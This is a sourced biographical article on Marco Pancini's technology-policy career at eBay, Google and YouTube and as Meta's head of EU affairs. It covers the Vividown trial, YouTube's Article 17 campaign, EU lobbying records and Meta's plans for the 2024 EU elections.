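# Marco Pancini: technology-policy career and role as Meta's head of EU affairs

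## What does Marco Pancini do at Meta?

Marco Pancini, a technology-policy executive and lawyer by training, was Meta's head of EU affairs in February 2024, the latest date for which a source confirms he held the post. The head of EU affairs leads dealings with EU institutions for Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Pancini previously worked for eBay, Google and YouTube.

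Marco Pancini is Meta's Head of EU Affairs, according to the byline of his statement on the company's website, *How Meta Is Preparing for the EU's 2024 Parliament Elections*. La Voce di New York quickly quoted the statement in *Meta crea team contro disinformazione e deepfake in vista di elezioni Ue* on 26 February 2024.

It is less clear when Pancini joined. The previous head of EU affairs, the Finnish politician Aura Salla, worked at the company from May 2020 to April 2023, according to an open letter by watchdog groups that Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026) published as *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*. Pancini's first European Parliament access badge as a Meta lobbyist started on 29 September 2023, according to LobbyFacts' *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited and its various subsidiaries*, a page of data from the EU Transparency Register, the public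 database of organisations that lobby the EU. The register lists him as Cesare Marco Pancini. He was therefore working for Meta by the end of September 2023, and he was head of EU affairs by the following February. The badge doesn't give a job title, so he may have been promoted between those dates.

It is unclear whether Pancini still holds the post in December 2026, because no source found from 2025 or 2026 confirms it. The expiry of Pancini's badge on 27 September 2024 is weak evidence of a departure, since these badges last about a year and several colleagues renewed theirs repeatedly. The LobbyFacts data dates from 11 May 2024, too early to show a renewal.

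Meta published Pancini's title as "Head of EU Affairs". "Head" and "director" get swapped, probably because Salla was both "Public Policy Director", which looks like a grade in the company, and "Head of EU Affairs", which looks like a function. La Voce di New York called Pancini head of Meta's "European division", which sounds like responsibility for the whole European business.

### The work of an EU affairs office

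No detailed description of Pancini's duties has turned up, but they were presumably much the same as those of Salla, who held the same title. Bruegel's *Aura Salla*, a speaker profile from the Brussels think tank, describes the job as overseeing the company's engagement with the European institutions and member states on EU policies. The watchdogs' letter adds that Salla was responsible for Meta's whole lobbying team.

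Three institutions make EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts each proposal. The European Parliament, with 720 elected members, and the Council, made up of national government ministers, then amend it and must agree on one text. One member of the Parliament, the rapporteur, leads its work on each law and negotiates on behalf of the other members, so a company with an interest in the law will want to make its case to the rapporteur.

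Salla's later career shows how much the role matters. Finnish voters elected Salla to the Parliament in 2024, and in February 2026 Salla became rapporteur for the Digital Omnibus, a Commission proposal to loosen several EU digital laws. The watchdogs asked the Parliament to withdraw the appointment. The Brussels Times' *Ex-Meta lobbyist put in charge of EU's digital rules* quotes one member who called the appointment unacceptable and another, Yvan Verougstraete, who thought inside knowledge of the platforms' strategies could help regulate them.

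Enforcement is split among more authorities. The Commission polices the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, and its AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models. National authorities enforce privacy law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Ireland's leads on Meta because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. The watchdogs count seven GDPR fines against Meta in five years, totaling €2.6 billion.

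Ania Helseth, who covers AI, media and intellectual property for Meta in Brussels, described the policy team's daily work in a podcast by the law firm Hogan Lovells, *HL Influencers*, apparently in spring 2025. She said the team works on rules that are still being written, while other colleagues handle compliance. It decides the company's position, answers the Commission's consultations and submits recommendations. It also checks that position with Meta's policy staff in places such as Australia, Singapore and the United States, because AI rules tend to be similar across regions.

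The team's work starts before the Commission makes a proposal. While preparing the Digital Omnibus, the Commission held five workshops it called "reality checks". Of the 138 attendees, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations, according to *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a critical study of register data by LobbyControl, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. Once a proposal reaches the Parliament and the Council, the team turns to members, their staff and national governments. Some of this happens in public, as on 24 June 2026, when a Meta representative took part in a hearing on child safety before the Parliament's consumer protection committee, as Jahangir (2026) reported in *EU Lawmakers Press Commission on Child Safety*.

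The job continues after a law is adopted, because a new law usually needs guidelines and codes to make it usable, and companies comment on those too. At the time of the podcast, Helseth was waiting for the final draft of the code that goes with the AI Act, and complained that so many parties had joined the drafting that it was getting harder to be heard. The job also includes trying to reopen existing laws. Helseth wanted the EU to pause the AI Act and reconsider parts of it. In a later paper quoted by LobbyControl, Meta said the Digital Omnibus "falls significantly short" and asked for a complete overhaul of the EU's digital rules.

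Lobbying can also include public campaigns. LobbyControl says Meta coordinated "EU needs AI", a September 2024 open letter in the name of European businesses, and estimates that at least a third of its supporters were Meta employees, funded by Meta or close partners of the company. This estimate comes from an opponent and does not link Pancini to the letter.

### The rules that apply to Meta

Three sets of rules matter most for the subjects on which Pancini has spoken for the company.

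The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, requires the biggest platforms to assess the risks their services pose to society, such as election manipulation, and take steps to reduce them. They must also give users a way to report illegal content and open some of their data to researchers. *DSA vs. Reality* (2026), published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, describes the DSA as the first EU law to require platforms to assess these risks.

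Meta has faced enforcement under this law for most of the time since Pancini arrived. On 30 April 2024, about two months after the election statement, the Commission opened formal proceedings over whether Meta was doing enough against disinformation, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported in *EU opens probe into Meta for disinformation handling*. On 3 December 2026, EUbusiness reported in *Meta 'failing to protect users from scam ads', says EU* (2026) that the Commission had preliminarily found Meta in breach of EU internet rules for failing to protect users from fraudulent advertisements. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation, which the company can answer before any final decision. Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026), published the same day, covered another part of the law in relation to Facebook and Instagram.

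The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Meta develops such models, so it has to document them, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The voluntary General-purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 gives developers one way to show that they comply, but Meta refused to sign it. According to Helseth, negotiators were under political pressure when they added the chapter on general-purpose models, almost at the last moment, to a law that had originally focused on high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus would delay parts of the Act, including protections against high-risk systems.

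The Code of Practice on Disinformation is also voluntary. Signatories promise measures such as cutting off advertising money for disinformation, making political advertisements recognisable and working with fact-checkers, and report on their progress. Since July 2025 it has been a code of conduct under the DSA, so the Commission can use it to judge whether a platform is doing enough about the risks. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026) is the company's seventh under the 2022 version and covers Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp for the second half of 2025.

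Meta's register entry, as of May 2024, lists many more EU files that it works on. They include the expected laws on privacy, copyright, political advertising and child sexual abuse material, but also the Batteries Regulation, energy efficiency, radio spectrum and PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The last four make more sense for a company that sells headsets and smart glasses. In *Can Europe Seize the AI Moment?*, a speech in Brussels in March 2026, Reinisch cited the EU's requirement for replaceable batteries as an example of a rule that does not suit AI glasses.

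### Colleagues and superiors

Markus Reinisch, who gave that speech, is Meta's vice-president of public policy for Europe and the person a head of EU affairs would most likely report to. According to 5G Italy's *Markus Reinisch*, he joined Meta in 2018 and is responsible for its policy strategy across the region and, since 2022, its economic policy strategy. The chief global affairs officer ranks above the regional vice-presidents. Meta's *Joel Kaplan* gives that title to Kaplan, a former White House deputy chief of staff who joined the company in 2011. Kaplan took over global affairs from Nick Clegg in January 2025, so Clegg was at the top of this chain when Pancini signed the election statement. The chain is inferred from job titles, as no source found states whom Pancini reports to.

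The deputy head is Marisa Jimenez, a Spanish lawyer who once led Google's public policy on privacy and advertising. According to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*, she came to Meta in February 2018 with another double title, deputy head of EU affairs and public policy director. She was therefore in the Brussels office throughout Salla's tenure, and she was still on its list of badge holders in May 2024.

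Michela Palladino is responsible for child safety. According to the International Institute of Communications' *Michela Palladino*, Palladino joined in November 2018, spent a year on loan to the safety policy team doing work that included advising on product development, and has led the EU team's work on online safety since August 2022.

Helseth and Leonardo Calini share the AI work. Helseth has been at the company since May 2016, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Ania Helseth*. Calini, also a lawyer, is listed as policy lead for competition and AI foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products run) in CERRE's *Leonardo Calini*. Combining AI with competition in one job suggests that the company treats AI models partly as a question of market power. Most of these profiles are undated, so they show who has held each job but not who holds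 it now.

### Lobbying figures and recorded meetings

On 11 May 2024 Meta's register entry declared 41 lobbyists, equal to 18.45 full-time posts. The gap between the two numbers is large because most of the 41 lobbied for only part of their time:

| Share of working time | People | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 10.00 |
| 75% | 3 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 4 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 12 | 3.00 |
| 10% | 12 | 1.20 |
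| Total | 41 | 18.45 |

According to a note in the entry, the staff figures cover Meta's 2022 financial year and exclude anyone who spends 5% or less of their time on lobbying. The figures therefore describe the team Salla ran, before Pancini received his first Parliament badge. In May 2024, seven people held Parliament badges for Meta, including Pancini, Jimenez, Palladino and Calini.

Meta declared a cost of between €9 million and €10 million for 2023. It named 14 outside firms that did part of the work, and the best paid, Trilligent Belgium, received between €400,000 and €500,000. By 11 May 2026, the date of the data behind LobbyControl's study, Meta was declaring €10 million or more a year, the most of any company and more than double its 2020 figure.

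Meetings are harder to pin on a person. LobbyFacts lists 222 between Meta and the top of the Commission from November 2014 to May 2024. "Top" here means commissioners, the members of their private offices (known as cabinets) and directors-general, who run the departments. The Commission does not routinely publish meetings with more junior officials, who do much of the drafting. Fourteen of the 222 took place after Pancini's badge began. Two of those dealt with payments and financial data, one with women's safety online and one with preparations for the Davos forum. The other ten concerned platforms, privacy or AI:

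| Date | Subject | For the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| 13 Oct 2023 | DSA and Digital Markets Act | Roberto Viola, director-general |
| 23 Oct 2023 | Disinformation, political advertising, AI | Vice-President Věra Jourová |
| 30 Nov 2023 | AI | President Ursula von der Leyen's cabinet |
| 30 Nov 2023 | Data protection | Commissioner Didier Reynders's cabinet |
| 1 Dec 2023 | AI Act | Werner Stengg, cabinet member |
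| 16 Jan 2024 | Disinformation, AI, DSA, 2024 elections | Jourová and cabinet |
| 19 Feb 2024 | Elections | Jourová's cabinet |
| 21 Feb 2024 | Data protection | Reynders and cabinet |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Protection of minors online | Jourová's cabinet |
| 23 Apr 2024 | Fraud and scam prevention | John Berrigan, director-general |

The entries name only the Commission's participants, so they don't show whether Pancini attended any of these meetings, including the one on 19 February 2024, a week before the press reported the election statement.

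Later records have the same gap. The watchdogs' letter mentions lobby meetings between Salla, by then a member of the Parliament, and Meta in September 2024 and January 2025, but doesn't name the company's representatives. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU bodies handle personal data and advises on new laws. Its *Minutes of the meeting with Meta on 20 April 2026* (2026) cover a meeting in Venice that Meta had requested. Meta presented its generative AI products, welcomed the Digital Omnibus and objected to draft guidance on how the DSA and the GDPR fit together. It argued that one reading of the GDPR's rule on automated decisions would make its platforms less safe. The minutes name the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, but identify the other side only as "Meta Platforms".

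## What did Pancini do at eBay, Google and YouTube?

Pancini began his career at two auction websites, then worked for Google and its subsidiary YouTube from September 2009 or earlier until at least October 2021. Most of his recorded public statements for Google and YouTube concern how far a website is legally responsible for what its users upload.

### Auction sites and Google Italy

The only source found for Pancini's early career is a 2014 speaker biography from the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting on internet policy. According to the biography, he studied law and then joined the start-up team of iBazar, which it describes as Europe's first online auction site. The American auction company eBay bought iBazar in 2001, and Pancini moved to eBay as a result. From 2002 to 2007 he headed a team or department, presumably at eBay. No source found gives his full title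 or the dates when he studied law and joined iBazar.

He probably joined Google between 2007 and 2009. On 22 September 2009, Pancini (2009) signed a message to the mailing list of Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, as "European Senior Policy Counsel" at Google Italy. A policy counsel is usually a lawyer who deals with lawmakers and upcoming rules rather than the company's court cases. In the message, he recommended an article published the day before in the French newspaper Libération about the Vividown trial in Milan, in which four Google executives faced criminal charges over a video that none of them had seen.

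### The Vividown case

In May 2006 four students at a technical school in Turin filmed themselves bullying an autistic classmate. On 8 September someone uploaded the film to Google Video, Google's free video site at the time. It stayed there for two months and did well in the section for the funniest videos, according to Blitz Quotidiano (2010). That report and several others wrongly described the boy as having Down's syndrome, probably because the students mentioned Vivi Down, an Italian association for people with the syndrome, in the film. *The Italian Google Verdict* (Moscon, 2010) recounts that Vivi Down complained to the police. Google removed the film on 7 November.

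Google said it acted within hours of hearing from the police and helped them find the uploader. Accounts differ on whether she was prosecuted. Google wrote in *Serious threat to the web in Italy* (2010), a blog post published on the day of the verdict, that a Turin court had sentenced her to ten months of community service. But Google's defence lawyer, Giuliano Pisapia, told l'Unità (2010) that nobody had prosecuted the girl who put the film online, although Google had identified her.

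Prosecutors in Milan charged four people from Google: David Drummond, the chief legal officer and a former chairman of Google Italy's board; George Reyes, a former member of that board, who had since left the company; Peter Fleischer, the privacy counsel; and Arvind Desikan, who was responsible for Google Video in Europe. They charged all four with criminal defamation, on the theory that Google had a legal duty to stop the film from appearing. They also charged all but Desikan with unlawful processing of personal data under Article 167 of the Italian Privacy Code.

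The trial was under way when Pancini wrote to the mailing list. A week later an American engineer, Jeremy Doig, told a closed court hearing how Google Video worked, according to *US engineer defends Google in defamation trial* (2009).

Google's lawyers and the prosecutors disagreed about whether Google Video was a hosting provider or a content provider. Under the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a hosting provider (a company that stores other people's material) is not liable for that material if it removes anything illegal once it knows about it. Governments may not impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store. Google's lawyers said that Google Video was a host, that the uploader alone had to get the boy's consent, and that the free service made no profit. The prosecutors replied that Google managed the videos and stood to profit from them, which made it a content provider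 with responsibilities of its own.

On 24 February 2010 the judge, Oscar Magi, acquitted all four of defamation. He convicted Drummond, Reyes and Fleischer of unlawful data processing and gave each a six-month suspended sentence. The boy's family had withdrawn its complaint after reaching an agreement with Google. The city of Milan and Vivi Down had joined the case to claim damages but received nothing because their claims depended on the defamation charge.

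Pancini spoke for Google after the verdict. L'Unità called him the company's spokesman and quoted him as saying that the verdict was an attack on the principles of freedom on which the internet was built. He also said that Google would appeal, since his colleagues had not filmed, uploaded or watched the video. According to Blitz Quotidiano, he added that the court had made them criminally responsible for the illegal acts of others. Pancini was not a defendant himself, and no source found mentions him having a role in the legal defence.

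Pancini was mostly repeating the company's position. The blog post, signed by deputy general counsel Matt Sucherman, has nearly the same sentences in English. Claims Journal's *Italian Court Convicts Google Executives for Autism Video* (2010) reported that another Google representative, Bill Echikson, made the same points in Milan. Politicians also split over the verdict. Maurizio Gasparri of the governing PdL party called it exemplary and wanted new rules for monitoring online content, while Paolo Gentiloni of the opposition Democratic Party called it an alarming precedent. The American ambassador to Italy sided with Google.

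Magi's written reasons, published in April 2010, don't quite match what Pancini had said in February. Magi agreed with Google that nobody could expect a host to check thousands of videos before they appeared, and that the uploader had the duty to obtain the boy's consent. He held Google responsible more narrowly, for failing to tell users properly about their duties under privacy law. The only warning was in section 9 of the terms of service, and Magi found it too generic and too well hidden to work. He also found that Google hoped to earn advertising money from the service and had knowingly accepted the risk that sensitive data would spread. In theory, then, Magi convicted the executives over Google's own conduct, but the executives still received criminal convictions and suspended sentences over a badly placed privacy notice.

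The Milan appeal court overturned the convictions on 21 December 2012. It held that failing to give a privacy notice can lead to an administrative fine but is not the crime of unlawful data processing. *The Italian ‘Google Vividown’ case*, by the lawyers Liguori and De Santis, sets out the other grounds. The uploader, not Google, controlled the boy's data. The crime also requires an intention to profit or to cause harm, and the court found neither, because no sponsored link appeared on the video and the executives didn't know what it contained. Liguori and De Santis were not fully convinced, and noted that the court never explained why storing and deleting a video does not count as processing the data in it.

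The appeal court also considered whether Google could have filtered the film out, and thought that a duty to screen everything in advance would threaten free expression and change how the service worked. Jones Day's *Italian Appeals Court Overturns Google Privacy Convictions* (2013) quotes the judges as saying that deciding whether an image reveals sensitive information requires a judgment about meaning that cannot be delegated to a computer process. The question of which judgments can be left to software came up again in the copyright dispute, when Pancini was at YouTube.

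Italy's Supreme Court upheld the acquittals on 17 December 2013. According to *Supreme Appeal Court Finds Google Executives Not Liable for Violent Video* (Matzneller, 2014), the court classified Google Video as a hosting provider, which did not have to monitor uploads or search for violations. Only the uploader was liable, provided that the host removed or blocked the material as soon as it knew. Google had taken essentially this position from the start.

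### The move to Brussels

By then Pancini had left Italy for Google's Brussels office. He told the Nexa list about the move on 7 March 2011, signing as "Senior Policy Counsel" (Pancini, 2011). His title no longer included "European", but the move put him close to the institutions that write EU law, including the hosting rules that had decided the Milan case.

In 2014 Pancini was a speaker in a session on child safety online at the Internet Governance Forum in Istanbul. The forum brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners but makes no binding decisions. The sources found do not record what he said there.

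At some point between the move to Brussels and August 2021, Pancini left Google's policy team for the one at YouTube, which Google has owned since 2006. He became Director of Public Policy for YouTube EMEA (Europe, the Middle East and Africa).

### Article 17 and YouTube's campaign

YouTube's biggest European policy dispute in those years was over the 2019 Copyright Directive, especially Article 17 (Article 13 in the drafts). In copyright cases, the article removed much of the protection that Google had relied on in Milan.

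Article 17 applies to sites that store large amounts of material uploaded by users and organise and promote it for profit. Under the older rules, a site could wait for a complaint and then remove the video. Under Article 17 the site itself is treated as making the work available to the public, and therefore needs permission from the rightsholder. A site without permission is liable for the infringement unless it can show three things:

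- It made its best efforts to get permission.
- It made its best efforts to keep out specific works, once rightsholders had supplied the information needed to recognise them.
- It acted quickly on complaints and made its best efforts to stop the same works from coming back.

Users keep the right to quote, criticise and parody. Sites must give them a way to complain about wrongful blocking, and the article must not lead to a general duty to monitor.

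YouTube campaigned hard against the draft. In October 2018 its chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, urged its video creators to speak out against Article 13, and YouTube ran a page under the slogan "Save Your Internet". Google's *Now is the time to fix the EU copyright directive*, published shortly before legislators settled the final text, argued that a company that reasonably helps rightsholders should be no more liable for uploads than a telephone company is for conversations. Google also wanted the law to require rightsholders to supply reference files and precise notices, such as the addresses of infringing videos.

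Google said it was not alone, citing civil rights organisations, academics, start-ups, small publishers and more than 4.5 million people who had signed a petition. The allies it named did not all have the same interests. Civil rights groups mostly feared that sites would install automatic filters that blocked lawful speech, while Google already had such a filter and worried first about liability.

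The record companies, on the other side, complained of a "value gap". They said that because the hosting rules protected YouTube, it could offer user-uploaded music and negotiate from a strong position, and so paid much less per listener than a subscription service such as Spotify. For them, the point of the article was to make YouTube liable, which would force it to negotiate for licences.

Google got part of what it wanted. The duty to keep works out depends on information from rightsholders, much as Google had asked, but the liability remained.

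### The August 2021 statement

EU countries had until 7 June 2021 to put the directive into national law, and many were late. On 31 August Pancini signed *YouTube's approach to copyright* (2021), a statement of how YouTube meant to comply. He wrote that YouTube supported updating copyright rules and was working with policymakers to implement Article 17, and he didn't repeat the arguments against liability. YouTube now uses the address of its old "Save Your Internet" campaign page for an unsigned copy of the statement.

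Most of the statement is about Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material. A rightsholder, such as a record company, gives YouTube a reference copy of a song or film. YouTube turns it into a digital fingerprint, a compact description of the sound or picture, and compares new uploads with its stored fingerprints. When part of an upload matches, the system makes a claim for the rightsholder and does what the rightsholder chose in advance: block the video, leave it up and collect the advertising money, or leave it up and only track the viewing figures. The uploader can dispute the claim, but the rightsholder who made it makes the first decision on the dispute.

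Pancini gave these figures:

| Subject | Figure in the statement |
|---|---|
| Investment in copyright tools such as Content ID | More than $100 million |
| Content ID claims in which the rightsholder leaves the video up and earns from it | More than 95% |
| Payments to media companies, creators and artists over three years | $30 billion |
| Payments to the music industry over twelve months | More than $4 billion |
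| Share of the music payments from users' videos claimed through Content ID | 30% |

The $30 billion covers all of YouTube's payments to media companies, creators and artists, including the share of advertising money that people earn from their own videos, so it doesn't measure what Content ID brought in. The music figures are closer to that. Thirty percent of $4 billion is about $1.2 billion in a year, from videos that a record company could have had blocked. This is a strong argument that matching can pay rightsholders as well as protect them. But it doesn't settle the record companies' complaint about how much YouTube paid compared with services that had to license their music first, and the statement has no figure for that comparison.

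The 95% figure shows that rightsholders usually prefer money to removal, but it doesn't measure how often their claims are right. If a video lawfully quotes a few seconds of a song, a record company can mistakenly claim it and collect the income while the video stays online, and that claim still counts toward the 95%.

Users' groups saw this as the weak point. Content ID can recognise that two recordings match, but it can't reliably tell whether the second use is a parody, a review or a plain copy. The Milan appeal court had made a similar observation about privacy. Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the central parts of Article 17 on grounds of free expression. The court refused in April 2022, but said that a filter that could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with free expression. In his statement eight months earlier, Pancini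 had included users among those whose fundamental rights YouTube wanted to protect, but he had not explained how it would protect a parody or a quotation.

Smaller rightsholders had a different complaint, because YouTube reserves Content ID mainly for those with large catalogues and frequent claims. Pancini offered them some help. YouTube had opened its Copyright Match Tool, a simpler system that looks for copies of a video, to anyone who had made a successful removal request, even if they didn't publish on YouTube. People requesting a removal could also ask YouTube to stop further copies. YouTube would also add a form to its help pages for people who wanted to discuss a licence.

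Pancini did not link these measures to particular parts of Article 17, but they fit the three conditions well. The licensing form would help YouTube show that it had sought permission. Content ID would help show that it had tried to keep known works out, and the option to stop further copies would help show that it had tried to keep removed works from returning. YouTube had built much of this before the directive and could now present it as a plan for complying.

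He also made an economic case, citing an estimate by the consultancy Oxford Economics that YouTube's creators added about €775 million to Germany's GDP in 2019 and supported the equivalent of 25,000 full-time jobs.

### The meeting with Russian lawmakers

On 25 October 2021, Pancini met members of the security and anti-corruption committee of the State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, at a time when the Russian government wanted YouTube to remove far more content. Russia had just said it would seek to fine Google a percentage of its annual Russian turnover for repeatedly failing to delete banned material, Euronews (2021) reported. On the day of the meeting, the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, said it was technically able to slow YouTube down.

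Google published its version of his remarks in Russian. Pancini (2021) again began with the economy, this time citing research that Google had commissioned. The research estimated the benefit of Google's products to Russian companies at about 1 trillion roubles ($13.5 billion) for 2021. He added that foreign viewers accounted for more than 60% of the time spent watching Russian videos on YouTube.

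He also said that Google had complied with 96.2% of requests in 2020 under a Russian law on removing material from search results. Euronews presented this as Google's compliance with deletion requests in general, which is broader than what Google wrote. He added that YouTube had removed more than 489,000 videos in Russia in the first half of 2021. Google gave that number right after a worldwide total for videos that broke YouTube's own rules, so most of the videos in Russia were probably removed under those rules rather than on orders from the Russian state.

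The lawmakers were not satisfied. Vasily Piskarev, who headed a parliamentary commission on foreign interference, said that about 2,650 illegal items were still online at the start of October. He also said that Pancini blamed technical difficulties, but Google's account does not include this remark. Both sides agreed that Google had paid its fines of about 32 million roubles ($455,000). That sum is trivial for Google, which helps explain why Russia wanted fines based on turnover.

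Asked why YouTube had removed two German-language channels of the Russian state broadcaster RT, Pancini said that one had been banned from posting for seven days for breaking the rules on COVID-19 misinformation, and that its owners had used the other to get around the ban. He also described new rules against false claims that fraud had changed the result of an election. These covered Germany's 2021 election and past American presidential elections but not Russia's, although some of YouTube's other election rules applied everywhere.

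He said less about other subjects. A new Russian law required large foreign internet companies to open offices in the country, and he would say only that Google's leadership knew about it. Asked about Crimea, which Russia annexed from Ukraine in 2014, he said that Google took no side in territorial disputes and that its local maps followed local law. The maps that users in Russia saw therefore showed Crimea as Russian law required.

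This meeting is the last dated evidence found of Pancini working at YouTube. He left within the next two years, before receiving his first European Parliament badge for Meta in September 2023.

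## What has Pancini said publicly for Meta about elections and AI?

Pancini's only known public statement for Meta is a post about the European Parliament elections of 6–9 June 2024, in which he set out how the company would deal with misinformation, influence operations and AI-generated content. The post doesn't mention the AI Act. No interviews, panel appearances or other posts by him for Meta from 2023 to 2026 were found in English or Italian.

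The post went up on a Sunday, according to VentureBeat's *Meta ramps up efforts to combat disinformation ahead of crucial EU elections*, so the date was 25 February 2024. Some coverage reads as though reporters had spoken to Pancini. La Voce di New York, for example, wrote that he gave assurances about the work of Meta's experts, but it was paraphrasing the post.

### The operations centre

The main announcement was an Elections Operations Center for the EU. It would bring together staff from Meta's intelligence, data science, engineering, research, operations, content policy and legal teams to look for threats on the company's apps and respond in real time. TikTok had announced "Election Centres" earlier the same month, as Silicon UK's *Meta Forms Team To Protect EU Elections From AI Risks* noted, but those were parts of the app where users could find reliable information about the vote.

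Reports disagree about who would run the centre. Digital Watch's *Meta takes action against disinformation and AI misuse ahead of EU elections* names Pancini as its leader, while The Next Web's *Meta taskforce to fight EU election disinformation as deepfake fears grow* (2024) says a team of intelligence experts would lead it. Pancini didn't name a leader. Digital Watch probably mistook the person announcing the centre for the person in charge of it, since a head of EU affairs wouldn't normally direct engineers and threat analysts. Pancini also gave no opening date or staff numbers and didn't promise to publish the centre's results, so outsiders have little to judge it by.

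### Fact-checking and influence operations

Meta removes only the most serious misinformation, which Pancini described as posts that could contribute to imminent violence or physical harm and posts meant to suppress voting. For other false posts, it relies on fact-checking partners. It had 26 in the EU, covering 22 languages, and three more were joining, in Bulgaria, France and Slovakia. At least two of the EU's 24 official languages had no partner at the time.

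When a partner debunks a post, Meta adds a warning label and shows the post to fewer people. For the elections, Meta would use keyword detection to group related posts so that partners could find them faster. It was also giving partners access to the Meta Content Library, a search tool for researchers, and working with the European Fact-Checking Standards Network to train fact-checkers to assess AI-generated media. Pancini did not mention that Meta's rules generally kept fact-checkers from rating politicians' own statements, which is an important exception in an election.

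Pancini treated influence operations as a separate problem, because a campaign can manipulate debate without saying anything false. Some operations are covert and use fake accounts, while others run openly through state-controlled media. Meta had taken down more than 200 covert networks since 2017, though he acknowledged that their operators keep trying to come back. The company labelled state-controlled media, and had blocked Russian outlets in the EU and demoted their posts worldwide.

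Pancini cited research by Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, which found that posting on the Russian outlets' pages had fallen 55% from pre-war levels and engagement 94%. This is the best evidence of an effect in the post, because it compares before and after. But it doesn't show whether the same messages moved to covert accounts or other sites.

### AI-generated images and advertisements

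Suppose someone uploaded a fake, AI-generated photograph of a candidate taking a bribe. Meta removes AI-generated content that breaks its ordinary rules, as it does any other content. This picture probably wouldn't break them, since it doesn't threaten anyone or mislead people about how to vote.

Meta might not have been able to tell that the picture came from an AI system. It already labelled photorealistic images from its own Meta AI, and it was building tools to label images from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, had explained earlier that month that these tools look for markers that the other companies embed in their image files. Someone who used a different generator, or stripped the markers out, could avoid the label. Meta also planned to let users disclose AI-generated video and audio, and might penalise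 those who didn't, but Pancini mentioned no such duty for still images.

A fact-checking partner who found the picture could still rate it "Altered", a category that covers faked or manipulated photos, audio and video. Meta would then label it, show it to fewer people and refuse to run it as an advertisement, but the post would stay online. If Meta decided the picture created a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter, it might add a more prominent label. Pancini didn't say how quickly any of this would happen, and a fake that appears the day before a vote can mislead voters before a fact-checker sees it.

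Anyone advertising on social issues, elections or politics had to disclose, "in certain cases", that they had used AI or other digital tools to create or alter a photorealistic image or video or realistic-sounding audio. Meta had listed the cases in November 2023: ads that showed a real person saying or doing something they hadn't, a realistic person who didn't exist, or an event that hadn't happened, and ads that altered footage of a real event. These advertisers also had to verify their identity, show that they lived in the EU and include a "Paid for by" disclaimer in their ads. Meta banned ads aimed at the EU that discouraged voting, claimed victory too early or questioned the legitimacy of the election.

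In December 2024 Clegg reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections, including this one. That suggests AI fakes were a smaller problem than many people had feared, although fact-checkers can only rate what they find and are most likely to miss the most convincing fakes.

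### The figures

Pancini's figures mostly measure Meta's activity, which is easier to count than its effectiveness. The broadest figures, $20 billion spent on safety and security since 2016 and about 40,000 people working on it, are worldwide totals, and he gave no budget for the EU elections.

Pancini wrote that more than 68 million pieces of content viewed in the EU on Facebook and Instagram between July and December 2023 had fact-checking labels. Meta's 26 fact-checking partners can't have read them all, since each would have had to rate about 2.6 million posts in six months. Software does most of the labelling. Once a partner has rated something, Meta searches for identical and near-identical copies, according to *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, its report on the second half of 2025. The 68 million therefore measures how widely Meta spread its labels. It doesn't show what share of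 false posts Meta labelled, or how many people saw the posts before the labels appeared.

The second figure is that 95% of people don't click through a fact-checking label to view the post. Pancini gave no period, country or method for it. If it is accurate, the label keeps most people from opening the post, though people scroll past most posts anyway. A fair test would compare labelled posts with similar unlabelled ones. People who don't click may also still believe the claim, since they may have seen it elsewhere.

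Meta removed 430,000 ads across the EU in the second half of 2023 because they lacked a disclaimer saying who paid for them. Many of them may have been truthful. The number doesn't show how many undeclared ads Meta missed, or how long the 430,000 ran before Meta caught them. A high total could mean that Meta enforced the rule well or that many advertisers ignored it.

### The Commission's case and the election dashboard

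Pancini had stressed how much Meta invested in safety. When the Commission opened proceedings against the company that April, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that big platforms must put enough resources into meeting their obligations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens formal proceedings against Facebook and Instagram*. Alexandre Alaphilippe, head of the research group EU DisinfoLab, said that voluntary commitments and declarations of intent were not enough to comply with EU rules. That is a fair criticism of the post, which relied partly on a voluntary code and a voluntary industry agreement on deceptive AI content.

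Two parts of the case concern matters Pancini hadn't mentioned. The news site Eunews (2024) reported that the Commission questioned Meta's practice of demoting political content in feeds and recommendations. The Commission also objected to Meta's plan to retire CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers, journalists and campaigners used to follow public posts in real time. Meta announced that closure in March 2024, after the post. Other parts concern how users report illegal content and, according to Eunews, deceptive advertising and disinformation. Meta replied that it had a well-established process for identifying and reducing risks and would give the Commission more details.

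On 3 June, three days before voting began, Meta released public dashboards for monitoring the elections. In *Meta's elections dashboard*, Oliver Marsh found them full of basic errors. Marsh is head of tech research at AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated systems, and had led a team building dashboards for the British prime minister's office.

Most of the errors came from the search terms. On Instagram, Meta had used the same German word list for Germany, Austria and Luxembourg, and it included some Lithuanian words. Short terms such as "ID" and "MP" brought posts about Ethiopia and South Africa into the dashboard for Sweden. On Facebook, users couldn't turn off a location filter. It removed irrelevant posts, but Marsh roughly estimated from a quick check that it also removed at least half of the relevant Austrian ones. He worried more that the filter might hide interference from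 abroad, one of the main things that election monitors look for.

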